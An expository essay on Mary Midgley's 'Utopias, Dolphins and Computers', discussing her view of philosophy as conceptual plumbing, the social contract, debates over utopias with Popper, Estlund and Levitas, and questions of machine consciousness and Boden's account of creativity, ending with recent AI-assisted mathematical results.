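# Mary Midgley's "Utopias, Dolphins and Computers": Philosophy, Utopias and Thinking Machines

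## The book and its idea of philosophy as plumbing

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was an English moral philosopher who wrote about human nature, animals, science and the environment, often for people who had never studied philosophy. In 1938 she went to Somerville College, Oxford, to read Classics, and made friends there with Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who also became well-known philosophers. In 1950 she married the philosopher Geoff Midgley and moved to Newcastle, where she was Senior Lecturer in philosophy at the university until she retired in 1980. Her first book, *Beast and Man*, came out in 1978, after she had brought up three sons. Robson reports in *Mary Midgley* that she was "jolly glad" of the delay, because before her fifties she had not known what she thought. Kidd's (2015) bibliography in *The Works of Mary Midgley* lists more than 280 items, and her last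 book, *What Is Philosophy For?*, appeared in 2018, shortly before her death at 99.

*Utopias, Dolphins and Computers* (1996), subtitled *Problems of Philosophical Plumbing*, collects twelve of Midgley's essays. They deal with utopias, education, feminism and war, personal identity, duties to animals and the environment, the claims people make for science, and artificial intelligence. According to Kidd's list, seven had already been published under the same title or nearly the same. "Myths of Intellectual Isolation" appeared in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* for 1988–89. "Homunculus Trouble" and "The Use and Uselessness of Learning" appeared in 1990, in the *Journal of Social Philosophy* and the *European Journal of Education* respectively. "Philosophical Plumbing" (1992) and "The End of Anthropocentrism?" (1994) were in Royal Institute of Philosophy supplements. "Visions,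 Secular, Sacred and Scientific" had a shorter title when it ran in *Milltown Studies* in 1994 and the *Hastings Center Report* in 1995, and "Sustainability and Moral Pluralism" came out in *Ethics and the Environment* in the same year as the book. Kidd gives no earlier date for the other five, which include "Practical Utopianism", "Is a Dolphin a Person?" and "Artificial Intelligence and Creativity", though earlier versions may exist under other titles.

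The press liked the book. Routledge quotes the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the pleasure of reading it, and *The Sunday Times* on its value as an antidote to "loony scientism" (scientism is the belief that science can answer every question worth asking). The publisher chose these quotations to sell the book, and they praise Midgley's style and temper more than they test her arguments. Academic reviews came more slowly. Moira Hicks reviewed the book for *Women's Philosophy Review* in 1997, *Philosophy in Review* published *Mary Midgley, Utopias, Dolphins and Computers* (1998), and Okruhlik (1999) reviewed it for *Dialogue*. The most useful press comment is from *New Scientist*, whose reviewer read the book as an attack on the saying that a thing may be right in theory but not in practice. Midgley thinks that if an idea fails in practice, something is wrong with the theory and someone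 should look for the fault, which is more or less what she means by plumbing.

### Pipes that nobody planned

The essay *Philosophical Plumbing* (1992) starts from the claim that philosophy is needed, whatever else it may be. Midgley argues for this by comparing the pipes under an elaborate culture's houses to the concepts, such as duty, freedom and society, that underlie its arguments, laws and habits. People depend on both systems but rarely notice them until something goes wrong. Nobody designed either system as a whole. People altered both bit by bit over centuries to suit new ways of living, so both are now intricate and hard to mend. Ambitious people have tried to rebuild them, but the existing systems are too extensive for a completely new start.

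That last step rules out much of what philosophers have hoped to do. In *The Myths We Live By*, Midgley (2003) gives the example of Descartes, who compared the thought of his day to a badly laid-out old town that would be better demolished and rebuilt on a regular plan. She is equally impatient with the habit, which she traces to Nietzsche, of announcing the death of God or Art or Metaphysics. She thinks prominent ideas do not die until people have resolved the problems inside them. Instead, they gradually turn into something else, which may be hard to recognise. Philosophers, like plumbers, therefore have to work with what earlier repairers left.

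The philosopher's job is harder than the plumber's because faulty concepts are harder to notice than faulty pipes, and finding the fault is half the work. A burst pipe drips through the ceiling, but bad concepts, as Midgley (1992) puts it, "just quietly distort and obstruct our thinking". People can live with them for generations and notice, at most, that certain questions have become strangely difficult.

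The other half calls for two gifts that seldom go together. Midgley writes that great philosophers "must be lawyers as well as poets". The poet supplies a new vision of the subject that shows which way to go, and the lawyer doggedly works out what going that way does and does not commit anyone to. She complains that universities favour the lawyers because examiners can test logical competence but not creativity. Philosophy then becomes "fine plumbing" that specialists do for one another, while everyone else gets their visions from evangelists, social scientists, literary critics or science fiction, without the careful thinking that should come with them. Haste makes this worse. According to IAI's *In Memory of Mary Midgley*, she thought that philosophers who write quickly to satisfy assessors almost have to accept their predecessors' background assumptions and quarrel over details.

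### The social contract, worked through

Her main example is the social contract, the idea that obligations rest on an agreement among free, independent individuals. It began as a repair, at a time when monarchs in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries claimed a divine right to rule and relied on it to start religious wars and persecute their subjects. Contract theorists answered that political authority comes from the consent of the governed. They based civic duty solely on a tacit agreement among rational, self-interested citizens, tested by regular voting. Midgley does not object to this as an answer to the monarchs' claims.

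The trouble came with success. The idea slipped under the floorboards, and people stopped seeing it as an answer to one question about government and began to treat it as the shape of obligation in general. A contract needs parties who can understand terms and agree to them. Midgley asks what then becomes of everybody and everything that cannot:

- children, people unable to speak for themselves, the insane, and people not yet born;
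- animals and plants, oceans, rainforests and the Antarctic;
- people in one country whom another country harms by a perfectly democratic decision;
- minorities who must live under decisions they voted against, a problem that worried John Stuart Mill.

None of these cases is marginal, and each is a problem for the contract model. Midgley remarks that if someone settles a conflict between villagers and elephants by asking what the parties have agreed, the elephants have lost from the start. Some theorists of international politics similarly conclude that we owe foreigners nothing, because rights arise only from contract and foreigners are not parties to ours. This follows well enough from the premise that rights arise only from contract, which is a reason to examine that premise closely.

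The contract model's second fault is that it treats the parties as separate people who were complete before they met and could part without loss. Midgley's counterexample is friendship. In a passage reproduced in *Mary Midgley's View of Philosophy as a Kind of Plumbing* (2006), she writes that old friends "are not pieces of Lego" fitted together for convenience. Each has changed the other, they have come to depend on one another, and the end of the friendship would wound them both. She prefers an organic model, in which people are members of one another, as limbs are of a body. She also explains why social atomism, the view of people as separate units, seemed reasonable for so long. It resembled the physics of its day, which reduced matter to hard, disconnected atoms like billiard balls, and it borrowed some of that physics' prestige. Physicists have since replaced these atoms with particles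 that are more like patterns of connection, but social atomism has persisted.

Midgley wants to keep the social contract as an essential defence against tyranny, but to treat it as "partial and provisional", one model among several, and use another where it does not fit. She offers no grand theory to replace it. Her best example of a repair already under way is the idea of human rights, which combines two conflicting convictions from the Enlightenment: that duties come from contract, and that humanity is one, so oppression is wrong wherever it happens. Human rights take their binding force from the first, which is civic and legal, and their reach from the second, which is based on sympathy. The combination is rough, and Midgley says plainly that reconciling the two still takes hard ethical thinking, but campaigners such as Amnesty International can use it. Similar work on the natural world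 has barely begun. People could extend the notion of a fellow citizen to distant humans, as the Stoics did long ago with their World City, but nobody has managed to extend it to coral reefs or the Siberian tundra.

In *Philosophical Plumbing*, a discussion that Banno (2021) opened on The Philosophy Forum, a contributor called NOS4A2 objects that Midgley confuses individualism with isolation, and that organic models extend too easily from friends to states, as happened in the twentieth century. This would be a serious objection if she had replaced the contract model with the organic one, but she keeps the contract model to guard against exactly this danger. Citizens can still insist that a government needs their consent, even if it claims to be a body of which they are members. But she gives no rule for cases where the two models conflict, and relies on judgement instead.

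### Visions and myths

Midgley also calls the social contract a *myth*, by which she means something that expresses a vision in symbols. A *vision*, in her writing, is a broad imaginative picture of the world that guides what people notice, expect and value. The social contract expresses a vision of a world of separate, self-interested units through the story of free individuals who come together and strike a bargain. She does not always keep the two terms separate, but the distinction helps with her later arguments.

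Near the start of *The Myths We Live By*, Midgley describes myths as networks of symbols that suggest ways of interpreting the world. "Myths are not lies", she writes, and they are not detached stories either. People meet far more facts than they can attend to, and how they imagine the world determines which ones seem important. They form their official, literal descriptions only after that selection. So a myth can mislead someone who has every individual fact right. Her usual example is machine imagery, which spread in the seventeenth century and still leads people to see living things as clockwork that humans might make and could remake to suit themselves. She considered using the machine model as an example in the 1992 essay but put it aside because it was already "wallowing in too many kinds of difficulty" for one article.

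Midgley (1992) argues that the hope of doing without myths is itself a highly fanciful myth. Some Enlightenment thinkers hoped for an age of purely literal language, in which words would report only scientific facts. But new ideas usually come first as images, and people test them as metaphors long before they can state them exactly.

A reviewer in Philosophy Now's *The Myths We Live By by Mary Midgley* complained that "myth", used like this, becomes something of a catch-all. The reviewer has a point. The word covers the social contract, the belief in inevitable progress, the belief that science can answer everything and much else, so calling an idea a myth tells the reader very little about what is wrong with it. Midgley has to add a more specific criticism each time, usually that people have taken a pattern that worked well for one subject and forced it on others. Robson points out that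 she never calls the contract myth false, only a typical Enlightenment simplification. A critic can check whether a pattern has been overextended in this way, in the contract's case by looking at the list of those it leaves out.

### Whose needs, and whose job?

If philosophy is like plumbing, somebody has to decide which ideas are faulty. McKinnell (2020), in *Philosophical Plumbing in the Twenty-First Century*, points out that particular people do philosophy at particular times, and that they are liable to do it in a way that suits themselves and those they serve. The idea of the social contract supports this point, since it worked well for the people who devised it. Until recently, as Robson notes in *Mary Midgley on Water and Thought*, it came with a picture of the legitimate citizen as a man, and women were living with that fault long before most philosophers recognized it. Children,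 animals and the unborn are worse placed still, because they cannot ask anyone to fix the faults that affect them.

Midgley had raised a similar worry decades earlier. In the 1950s she wrote a radio talk for the BBC, *Rings & Books*, which opens with the claim that practically all the great European philosophers were bachelors. She lists eleven unmarried and three married. But two of the eleven, Francis Bacon and George Berkeley, had wives, and nine against five is hardly "practically all". Her suspicion does not depend on the exact count, though. She wondered whether men who had never lived with women or children might come to think of the mind as solitary, and whether a pregnant woman would ever have reached Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The editor rejected the script as a "trivial, irrelevant intrusion of domestic matters into intellectual life".

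McKinnell concludes that philosophy and society need a diversity of voices. A repair can still be judged by shared standards, not just by whether it suits the people who shout loudest. The clash between contract and the unity of humanity was a fault by standards that the contract's own defenders accepted. Anyone could have used those standards to argue with them, but someone is more likely to do so when there are more voices.

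Some readers also doubt that specialists can fix concepts at all. The forum contributor fdrake argues that either people in every field already sort out their own conceptual muddles as they arise, or philosophy is part of each field from the beginning. Either way, on this view, philosophers have no skill that others lack. Another contributor, Janus, goes further and calls the comparison with plumbing hubris, because social life evolves and contains no identifiable part that an expert could take out and replace.

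Midgley concedes some of this. She says in the essay that abstract speculation "cannot work alone", and she claims only that a culture which argues in words needs somebody to state its problems in words. Elsewhere she compares philosophy to speaking in prose, which people do all their lives, well or badly. On Robson's reading, trained philosophers differ from everyone else in range and detail, if at all, and their training teaches them to trace where a problem comes from. Kidd, in *Mary Midgley and our Need For (Good) Philosophy*, warns that trained specialists grow too fond of their tools, apply them to everything, and then judge the work good because they used the tools they like. Kidd's remedy is to have many people with different tools who tolerate one another.

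The comparison probably fails here, because a plumber can finish the job while the family is away, but a concept is mended only when other people start to think with it. The tribute in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of toleration, a concept that somebody once had to invent and that people are still learning to use, rather as they learn a musical instrument. The history of the social contract supports both Midgley and her critics. A few theorists did put a new concept into general use, and it helped to bring down the divine right of kings, which is more than Janus would allow, but they had no control over how the concept was used afterwards.

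## What utopias are for

A utopia is an imagined society that someone uses to show what is wrong with the present one or what to aim at. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 as a pun on the Greek for "good place" and "no place", but Plato's *Republic* is a much older example. The people of More's Utopia use gold for chamber pots and slaves' chains, a detail that mocks Europe's love of gold but offers little practical guidance on government. Prospect's *The case for minor utopias* describes most utopian writing as indirect social criticism of this kind. In ordinary English, though, a "utopian" scheme is one that cannot work, so the title of Midgley's *Practical Utopianism* (1996), a twelve-page essay near the front of the book, looks like a contradiction. It seems less contradictory alongside what she wrote elsewhere about visions, the imaginative pictures that guide what people notice and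 value.

### Guidance without a building plan

People seldom notice the picture of society they grew up with. In his introduction to *The Essential Mary Midgley*, a selection of his mother's work, David Midgley (2005) explains that people who have learned only one world-view take it to be simply how things are, and find out that it is a view only when they look through a different one. An imagined society can give readers that different view. For example, reading about a country where chamber pots are made of gold may lead them to wonder what the gold in their own banks is for.

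A picture can also guide people without being exact. David Midgley gives the example of light, which Newton imagined as a stream of tiny particles and Huygens as waves in a fluid. Neither had found out what light fundamentally is, but other people could work with both pictures, refine them and make better predictions. Reformers can use an imagined society in the same way, as a suggestion about where to look and what to try, and can change it when they see the results. This differs from a building plan, which stays the same if the builders depart from it, because the mistake is theirs.

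In *The Myths We Live By*, Midgley says that the dramatic simplicity of Enlightenment ideas attracted people, but is also their chronic weakness when anyone has to apply them in detail. Utopias have the same weakness. An author has to leave a great deal out to make a utopia striking, and readers go wrong when they forget the omissions or become so taken with one picture that they stop consulting others.

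### Descartes's town

Midgley's account of visions ought to apply to Descartes's wish to pull down the old town of existing thought and start again. In the passage she quotes, he says that chance, rather than the will of men using reason, seems to have placed the buildings in old cities. He prefers a town that a designer has set out "on an open plain to suit his fancy". Midgley treats this as a metaphor for philosophy, but it is also an imagined place that Descartes contrasts with a real one.

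Descartes judges a town by its order, picking out what a visitor would notice from a tower: straight streets, regular blocks and the work of one mind. He exaggerates the part that chance played in the old town. A crooked street may go round a hill or follow a stream, and the people who made it probably had a reason, though nobody planned the whole town. He also exaggerates the emptiness of the plain, because a philosopher who sets out to replace all existing ideas has to use some of them to plan the replacement.

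Descartes leaves out the town's inhabitants, who need somewhere to live during the demolition and may not want a town that suits the designer's fancy. This is Midgley's main complaint when the town stands for thought, since she regards ideas as habits of thinking and feeling that hold people's lives together, and nobody can move out of them while they are rebuilt. Readers can still accept his suggestion that an old layout is not sacred and that anyone may ask whether a particular street still leads anywhere useful, though this is a good reason to widen a street and a poor one to demolish the town.

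Midgley would rather compare human thought to an ecosystem, "trying painfully to adapt itself to changes in the world around it". Her comparison has an omission too, because people sometimes decide together to change, which an ecosystem cannot do. Descartes's picture at least includes a designer whom others could question.

### "Right in theory but not in practice"

This saying, which *New Scientist*'s reviewer took to be the book's target, lets people admire an idea and ignore it. Midgley's remarks about freedom in *The Myths We Live By* show how she argues against it. The Enlightenment put freedom above everything else, but complete commercial freedom, or complete freedom to carry weapons, can lead to serious harm and injustice. Midgley concludes that the theory is unfinished, rather than correct but in need of compromise in practice. Freedom was never the only ideal, and nobody has yet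 worked out what should happen when it conflicts with justice or compassion. She asks for "a more discriminating priority system", and drawing one up is theoretical work. Kant had replied to the same saying in a similar way in 1793, arguing that when a theory is of little use in practice, people need more theory.

Isaiah Berlin, quoted in *Prologue for Utopia in the Age of Survival*, thought that being utopian means recommending, on theoretical grounds and despite the facts, courses that nobody can follow. Midgley holds that a theory that recommends such courses is wrong even as a theory.

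Kidd gives the full title of another essay in the collection as "Homunculus Trouble, or, What is Applied Philosophy?" The phrase "applied philosophy" suggests that philosophers first finish a theory and somebody then puts it into practice. A homunculus is a little man, and philosophers use the word to mock explanations of thinking that put a smaller thinker inside the person. A pure theorist who did all the thinking and handed the results to a practical self would be such a homunculus. Kidd quotes Midgley's description of philosophy as "a continuous, necessary background activity", and if that is right, practical people have theories, good or bad, before any philosopher applies one.

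David Midgley says that Mary Midgley's commitment to practical questions went beyond applied philosophy in the sense of arguing for particular policies. He counts only two of her books as applied philosophy in the strict sense, *Animals and Why They Matter* and *Women's Choices*, which she wrote with Judith Hughes. He also connects her with Wittgenstein, who complained that philosophers in search of perfect logical order end up on ice, where the lack of friction makes conditions in a sense ideal but also makes it impossible to walk.

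Still, failure in practice does not always show that a theory is wrong. A good law may fail because officials took bribes. Midgley's own claim is milder. She writes that patterns of thought that served one age can cause serious trouble in the next, and that people often need to reshape them or balance them with others, but not necessarily drop them. When an ideal such as democracy is in trouble, she wants those who care about it to ask what is going wrong with the institutions that are supposed to express it. So a failure is a reason to inspect the ideal, the institutions and the fit between them, since the fault may lie in any of the three.

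### Popper's case against utopias

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought that utopian politics leads to violence. He argued this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and in a 1947 lecture, "Utopia and Violence". Utopian politicians first fix their picture of the ideal society, then judge every action by whether it brings that society nearer. But people disagree about the ideal, and Popper held that no scientific method can settle which ultimate aim is right. When two groups have different ideals, neither can prove the other wrong, so each must either convert the other by means other than argument or crush it.

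Rebuilding a whole society takes many years and upsets many people. A government that listened to their complaints would have to keep changing the plan, so it starts silencing them. Rebuilding also changes so much at once that nobody can tell which measure caused which result. Popper recommended piecemeal reform, which means picking out the worst present evils, trying a limited remedy, seeing what happens and correcting the mistakes. He thought people could agree much more easily that hunger or disease was bad than on what perfect happiness would be.

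Recent history seemed to support him. *Politics, Ideology and Utopia* describes how Popper and Berlin linked utopian dreams, especially socialist ones, to what socialism had produced in Europe. Webb (2016) recalls in *Educational Studies and the Domestication of Utopia* that after the Soviet Union fell, many people equated utopia with socialism and socialism with Stalinism.

Midgley agrees with much of this. She says the Marxist pattern of a complete and final revolution does not suit how ideas change, and the repairs she proposes are all piecemeal. She also traces Marxism and behaviourism to exaggerated hopes about what physical science could do, and complains that both claimed an authority that belonged to physics. Such a claim makes a vision harder to criticise, because its believers think it is a scientific result.

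Midgley disagrees with Popper about how reformers identify the evils to remove. She thinks they choose them with some picture of society already in mind. A government that sees society as a contract between citizens could remove evils one at a time for a century and never consider damage to a coral reef. Popper could answer that hungry people know they are hungry without any vision of society. That is true, but this answer works much less well for animals or people not yet born than for people who can speak and whom others will listen to.

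*In defense of utopia* argues that utopias usually become dangerous when their supporters keep the better life for an in-group and feel free to neglect, harm or even kill everyone else. Its example is the colonies of the Americas, which were utopias for the colonists and dystopias for the people they colonised. The colonised now oppose the vision forced on them with their own vision of a good place. Böker goes further in *The Concept of 'Realistic Utopia'*, arguing that radical, unconstrained utopianism itself helps to prevent authoritarian rule. This is plausible at least where a government defends itself mainly by claiming that nothing else is possible.

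Midgley's account does not refute Popper. She warns people to watch their visions carefully, but she has no rule that would stop a leader who mistakes a vision for a plan. Popper's rule is to keep each step small enough to learn from and correct, and Midgley's account gives no reason to reject it.

### Standards that nobody will meet

The political philosopher David Estlund defends demanding ideals on different grounds. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) imagines a critic who objects that people will never do what a theory of justice requires. He suggests replying, "I never said they would". He points out that some departure from how people behave is unavoidable, because a completely realistic theory would have to recommend that everybody go on exactly as they are.

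Estlund's argument depends on the difference between what people can do and what they are likely to do. He grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, and the chance that he will is very close to zero. Similarly, citizens might be perfectly able to treat minorities with respect and look after the vulnerable, and never do it. Estlund calls a theory that requires this of them "hopeless", but insists that it may still be true, because if people could meet the standard and do not, the defect is in the people.

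Midgley and Estlund are mostly discussing different failures, although their views appear to contradict each other directly. Estlund is concerned with people who do not do what a theory requires. In Midgley's main example, citizens and governments did adopt the social contract. They applied it widely and found that it left out elephants and foreigners, a problem that better behaviour would not have fixed.

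They disagree about some cases in between. Estlund suggests, for example, that people ought perhaps to be much more impartial than they are. He thinks that if they could be, their partiality is no argument against the standard. Midgley, as David Midgley presents her, held that reason consists in balancing conflicting natural human motives, including those from family and society. She would probably want to know what else people would lose along with their partiality before she agreed that the theory was sound and the people were at fault. It is often very hard to tell whether people cannot do something or merely will not, and the two philosophers start from opposite suspicions.

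Midgley and Estlund also want different things from a theory. In *Justice in Theory and Practice*, Laurence uses "practicalism" for the view that a theory of justice exists to guide political action, and "utopianism" for the view that thinking about a just society has an important part in such a theory. Midgley combines the two views in both her title and her work. Estlund holds that what is true about justice is a separate question from whether knowing it is useful.

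He admits that acting on an ideal has dangers, and one of his warnings applies to gradual reform. In a society of very impartial people, it might be best to have no schemes through which victims of injustice claim compensation, since such schemes can encourage people to think of themselves as victims. In a society like the present one, abolishing them could be a disaster. Adopting only part of an ideal may therefore do more harm than adopting none of it. This warning mostly doesn't apply to Popper, because his reformer starts from present evils and is not heading for an ideal. It applies more to Midgley, since she would let people borrow whatever seems useful from a vision.

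### Utopia as a method

In *Where there is no vision, the people perish*, the sociologist Ruth Levitas (2017) answers Popper more directly, writing that most utopias are hypotheses and not plans. She describes a method with three "modes". In the architectural mode, someone imagines a different society as a whole, including its work, schools, government and beliefs, in enough detail for readers to object to it, as they may object to the slaves in More's *Utopia*. In the archaeological mode, she uncovers the utopias that people hold without admitting it, and she finds them in the hopes of people who voted for Brexit or Donald Trump. In the ontological mode, she asks what each utopia assumes about human beings and what makes them happy.

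Levitas expects every utopia to fail as a complete design, because imagination never gets far from its own time. She sees this failure as a strength. No sensible person would want to carry out a whole utopia. People have to negotiate provisional versions together and keep criticising them. This fairly describes William Morris and H. G. Wells, who expected their imagined societies to change. It is less reassuring about political movements, which worried Popper, because a movement may take a utopia offered as a hypothesis and enforce it.

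Levitas and Midgley both think that imagination and feeling belong in serious thought, and Levitas's search for hidden utopias is much like Midgley's search for faulty pipes. But Levitas works on institutions, while Midgley works mainly on concepts, and Levitas wants far more change. She thinks climate change and growing inequality call for a complete change in social systems and ways of life, and that people need to imagine the new system as a whole. Midgley distrusts completely new starts and would mend one part at a time.

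Webb gives examples of utopias whose supporters try too hard to be practical. One is a Swedish project that a supporter presented as a "real utopia", in which a class of four- and five-year-olds spent a year drawing and making birds. Another is Chicago's system of elected school councils, which Webb thinks would seem familiar to any British school governor. He also criticises David Halpin, who offered a study of an energetic headteacher as a utopian thought experiment. In *Hope, utopianism and educational renewal*, Halpin lists Midgley's book among his sources and says utopias need to be realistic, and therefore realisable. Webb replies that a utopia teaches people most when it shows them a whole society.

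Midgley's favourite repair, the idea of human rights, does not fit neatly on either side of this dispute. Its makers built it from older ideas and left most of society undescribed, as a practical utopian might, but it still requires more than most governments have been willing to do.

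## Computers, creativity and the human mind

The last essay in *Utopias, Dolphins and Computers* is "Artificial Intelligence and Creativity". Durham University Library's catalogue of the *Mary and Geoff Midgley Papers* lists earlier printings of the other eleven essays but not of this one, so Midgley may have written it for the book. Routledge says Midgley uses philosophy to ask, among other things, why "we think intelligent computers will save us". This question about people's hopes was timely. In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. Midgley kept a newspaper cutting about Kasparov's defeat in a file she labelled "Illusory selves".

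Whether such hopes are reasonable depends partly on what a computer could be. Midgley wrote about this in several other works, including a book on ethics, a short article about zombies and the essay that "Dolphins" in the collection's title refers to.

### Three claims about programs

People who compare minds with computers may be claiming only that programs can model some thinking. A chess program may give psychologists ideas about how a person could choose a move, just as a weather program may help meteorologists understand how a storm develops. But a model of something need not be an example of it, as the philosopher John Searle illustrated in 1980 when he remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get them wet.

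A bolder claim is that a program could think, so that a computer running the right one would have a mind and not just model one. The boldest claim is that people are programs that currently run on brains. Anyone who hopes to outlive their body as a program needs this to be true. But it doesn't follow from the claim that a program could think, just as sparrows are not aeroplanes although both can fly. The computational picture of mind, the view that thinking is running a program, makes it easy to slide from the modest claim to the boldest one.

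Midgley objects most strongly to the claim that people are a kind of computer. J. M. Kerr reported in *Are we computerised meat?* (1995), a Times Higher Education review of *The Ethical Primate*, that she dismissed attempts to explain everything by reducing humans to programs on "computers made of meat". She saw "no general reason to expect one description to be the only right one".

Midgley explained this with maps in an essay on whether people ever really act. The essay became part of *The Myths We Live By*, and she shortened it under the title "The Many Maps Model". An atlas may show the same country on a political map, a rainfall map and a geological map. These maps are compatible, and nobody thinks that only the geological one shows the real country. Similarly, a neuroscientist could describe what happens in a woman's brain as she writes a letter, a programmer could draw a flow chart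 of the steps, and the woman could explain that she wanted to apologise. Anyone who asks why she wrote needs her explanation, however good the flow chart is.

This is a good argument against the claim that people are only programs. It is a weaker argument against the possibility of thinking machines, because a chess computer can also be described in several ways. An engineer can list its voltages, while its opponent can say that it is protecting its queen.

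In *The Ethical Primate*, as Kerr describes it, Midgley complains about biologists' habit of calling animals machines built by their genes. Organisms, unlike machines, have no designer who decided what they were for, and neither DNA nor evolution can act as one. She follows Darwin in tracing morality to conflicts between the motives of social animals, which humans notice much more clearly than other species do. A doctor who wants to go home but also wants to stay with a frightened patient has something to think about because she already cares about both. On this account, motives come before cleverness and give it problems to solve. Even a program that could weigh the doctor's options perfectly might not care about either of them.

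### Zombies and attention

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imagined creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no conscious experience. In *Conversations with Zombies*, Moody (1994) argued that however completely someone describes what thinking does, a being without feeling could conceivably fit the description. But Moody still expected consciousness to affect behaviour, with the difference showing in the culture of whole communities of speakers.

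The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed a set of replies the following year. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called zombies preposterous in the title of his paper, *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), and Kidd lists a two-page piece by Midgley in the same issue, "Zombies and the Turing Test". In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner could tell its typed answers from a person's. If zombies are possible, a machine could pass this test and feel nothing. Polger and Flanagan (1995) noted that philosophers often used zombies to show that the test was inadequate.

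Midgley thought the idea bizarre. In *Zombies Can't Concentrate* (2004), she complains that it treats consciousness as something that could be removed, like an appendix, without changing what people do. But attention is conscious, and it plainly has effects. Practised pianists can play for a while with their minds elsewhere, but if they go on too long the playing changes, and nobody learns the "Moonlight" Sonata unconsciously. The law treats driving without due care and attention much as it treats driving without proper brakes. Midgley concludes that attention is an ordinary cause in the natural world, like rain or measles.

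She applies this to Benjamin Libet's experiments, which some people take as evidence against free will. Libet asked volunteers to press a button whenever they decided to, and recorded a change in their brain activity about half a second before they felt they were deciding. One interpretation is that consciousness only confirms what the brain has already begun. Midgley answers that the volunteers already knew what they were going to do, because Libet had told them, whereas someone writing an article has to keep deciding what to do next. She adds that thoughts often come into consciousness gradually, shaped by what the person attended to in the past.

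Midgley's examples are strong evidence that consciousness matters in people, but they don't quite rule out zombies, which would behave like people without being conscious. When a pianist's mind wanders, the experience of attending stops, but so does the work that goes with it, such as listening for mistakes and correcting them. A defender of zombies can say that this work alone would keep the playing good. Midgley replies that conscious thought and the action that expresses it are conceptually linked, so the connection between them makes sense and is not a coincidence. That is true of how people explain their own actions, but it doesn't show that only conscious thought could do the same work.

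### Could a machine come to feel?

Later in the same article Midgley turns to machines. She says that artificial intelligence research aims at a capacity to solve problems "without subjectivity". Quite modest machines already have this capacity, and researchers can obviously develop it very far. The research does not aim at feeling, she argues, and could not produce it by accident. She compares expecting consciousness from better problem-solving to expecting cars to become conscious as they get faster, or expecting a traveller who keeps heading west to reach the South Pole.

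But evolution did not aim at feeling either. Midgley herself insists that it is not a designer, yet it produced dolphins and people. So her argument must depend on whether problem-solving and feeling really lie in different directions, as west and south do, rather than on what researchers intend. In making the comparison, she assumes that they do without showing it.

Functionalists hold that what makes something a pain or a belief is how it works within a larger system, whatever its material. On this view, a pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads to distress and efforts to get away. People have built clocks from brass wheels, quartz and dripping water, and each is a clock if it keeps time. If minds are like clocks in this respect, a computer with the right organisation would have a mind.

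*Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (Harnad, 2003) defends the possibility of machine consciousness more simply, by defining a machine as any physical system with causes and effects. By this definition, people are machines, so some machines can feel, and the question is which kinds. Midgley could accept this without conceding anything about computers, since the definition is broad enough to include volcanoes. She does not think feeling requires a soul. She allows that somebody might try to make a machine that felt, "perhaps by synthesising nerve-fibre or the like", and objects that this would be cruel.

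A functionalist would ask what nerve fibre has that a circuit with the same connections would lack, and Midgley does not answer this in her article. But functionalism does not show that any existing program has a mind, because a computer can reach the same answer as a person in a quite different way. It also doesn't imply that people are programs, since a program can sit unused on a disk for years, while functionalists describe the mind as an ongoing process, usually in a body with needs such as hunger.

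### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, was much more hopeful about what computers could explain. According to Times Higher Education's *Creative computing*, she studied a psychologist who denied that intentions could have a mechanistic explanation, and used computer programs to reinterpret his theories of purpose. She then did much the same for creativity. Many people thought creativity needed what Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, described in *Why People Think Computers Can't* as a "magical" gift that nobody could explain, which would mean that no machine could be creative.

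Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new to the whole of history, or only to the person who has it. A child who works out for herself why two odd numbers always add up to an even one has been creative in the latter sense, and Boden thinks that psychologists should begin there. She distinguishes three ways of doing it:

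- *Combining* familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as poets do in images and comedians do in puns. Programs have made up punning riddles by searching for words with similar sounds and related meanings.
- *Exploring* a conceptual space, which is Boden's name for a structured style of thought such as chess, tonal music or a school of chemistry. A composer may write a piece that fits the rules of a style but that nobody had thought of. The painter Harold Cohen's program AARON explored a style of drawing in this way.
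- *Transforming* the space by changing one of its rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Programs can do it by making random changes to their own rules and keeping the results that pass some test.

In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden says that computers can produce new ideas in all of these ways. She expected them to have more trouble judging ideas than producing them. A program can change its rules at random, but most of the results will be worthless, and somebody has to pick out the good ones. Combining ideas well is also hard for a program, because a good poetic image draws on so much of what people know about the world.

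Boden distinguished understanding human creativity from building creative machines, two aims that critics often confuse, and cared more about the first. She also separated whether a computer could appear creative from whether it could really be creative. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she calls it a plain factual mistake to say that no computer could even appear creative. Less impressive examples, she says, "already abound", though it does not follow that anyone will engineer a new Shakespeare. She argued in *The Creative Mind* that science alone could not settle whether a computer could really be creative, because the answer depends partly on whether people decide to give machines a place in the moral community.

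Midgley describes creativity in philosophy as the poet's gift of a new vision that shows which way to go. Boden's account covers some of this, since a new vision is much like a transformed conceptual space. They differ more over the word "valuable". For Boden, a program can contain a standard of value and use it to choose between ideas. Midgley would ask whose standard it is. Under Boden's three kinds of creativity, a program can reject a tune because its score is too low, without being bored by it as a composer would be.

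### Two conjectures

AI has recently produced mathematics that meets Boden's definition. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that points in a suitable grid give slightly more such pairs than there are points, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better as the number of points grows. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved this conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

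The other result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The conjecture is that if such a rule stretches or squeezes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another rule of the same kind will undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) discusses a three-dimensional counterexample found with the AI model Fable. Tao notes that mathematicians can check it extremely quickly but would have been highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

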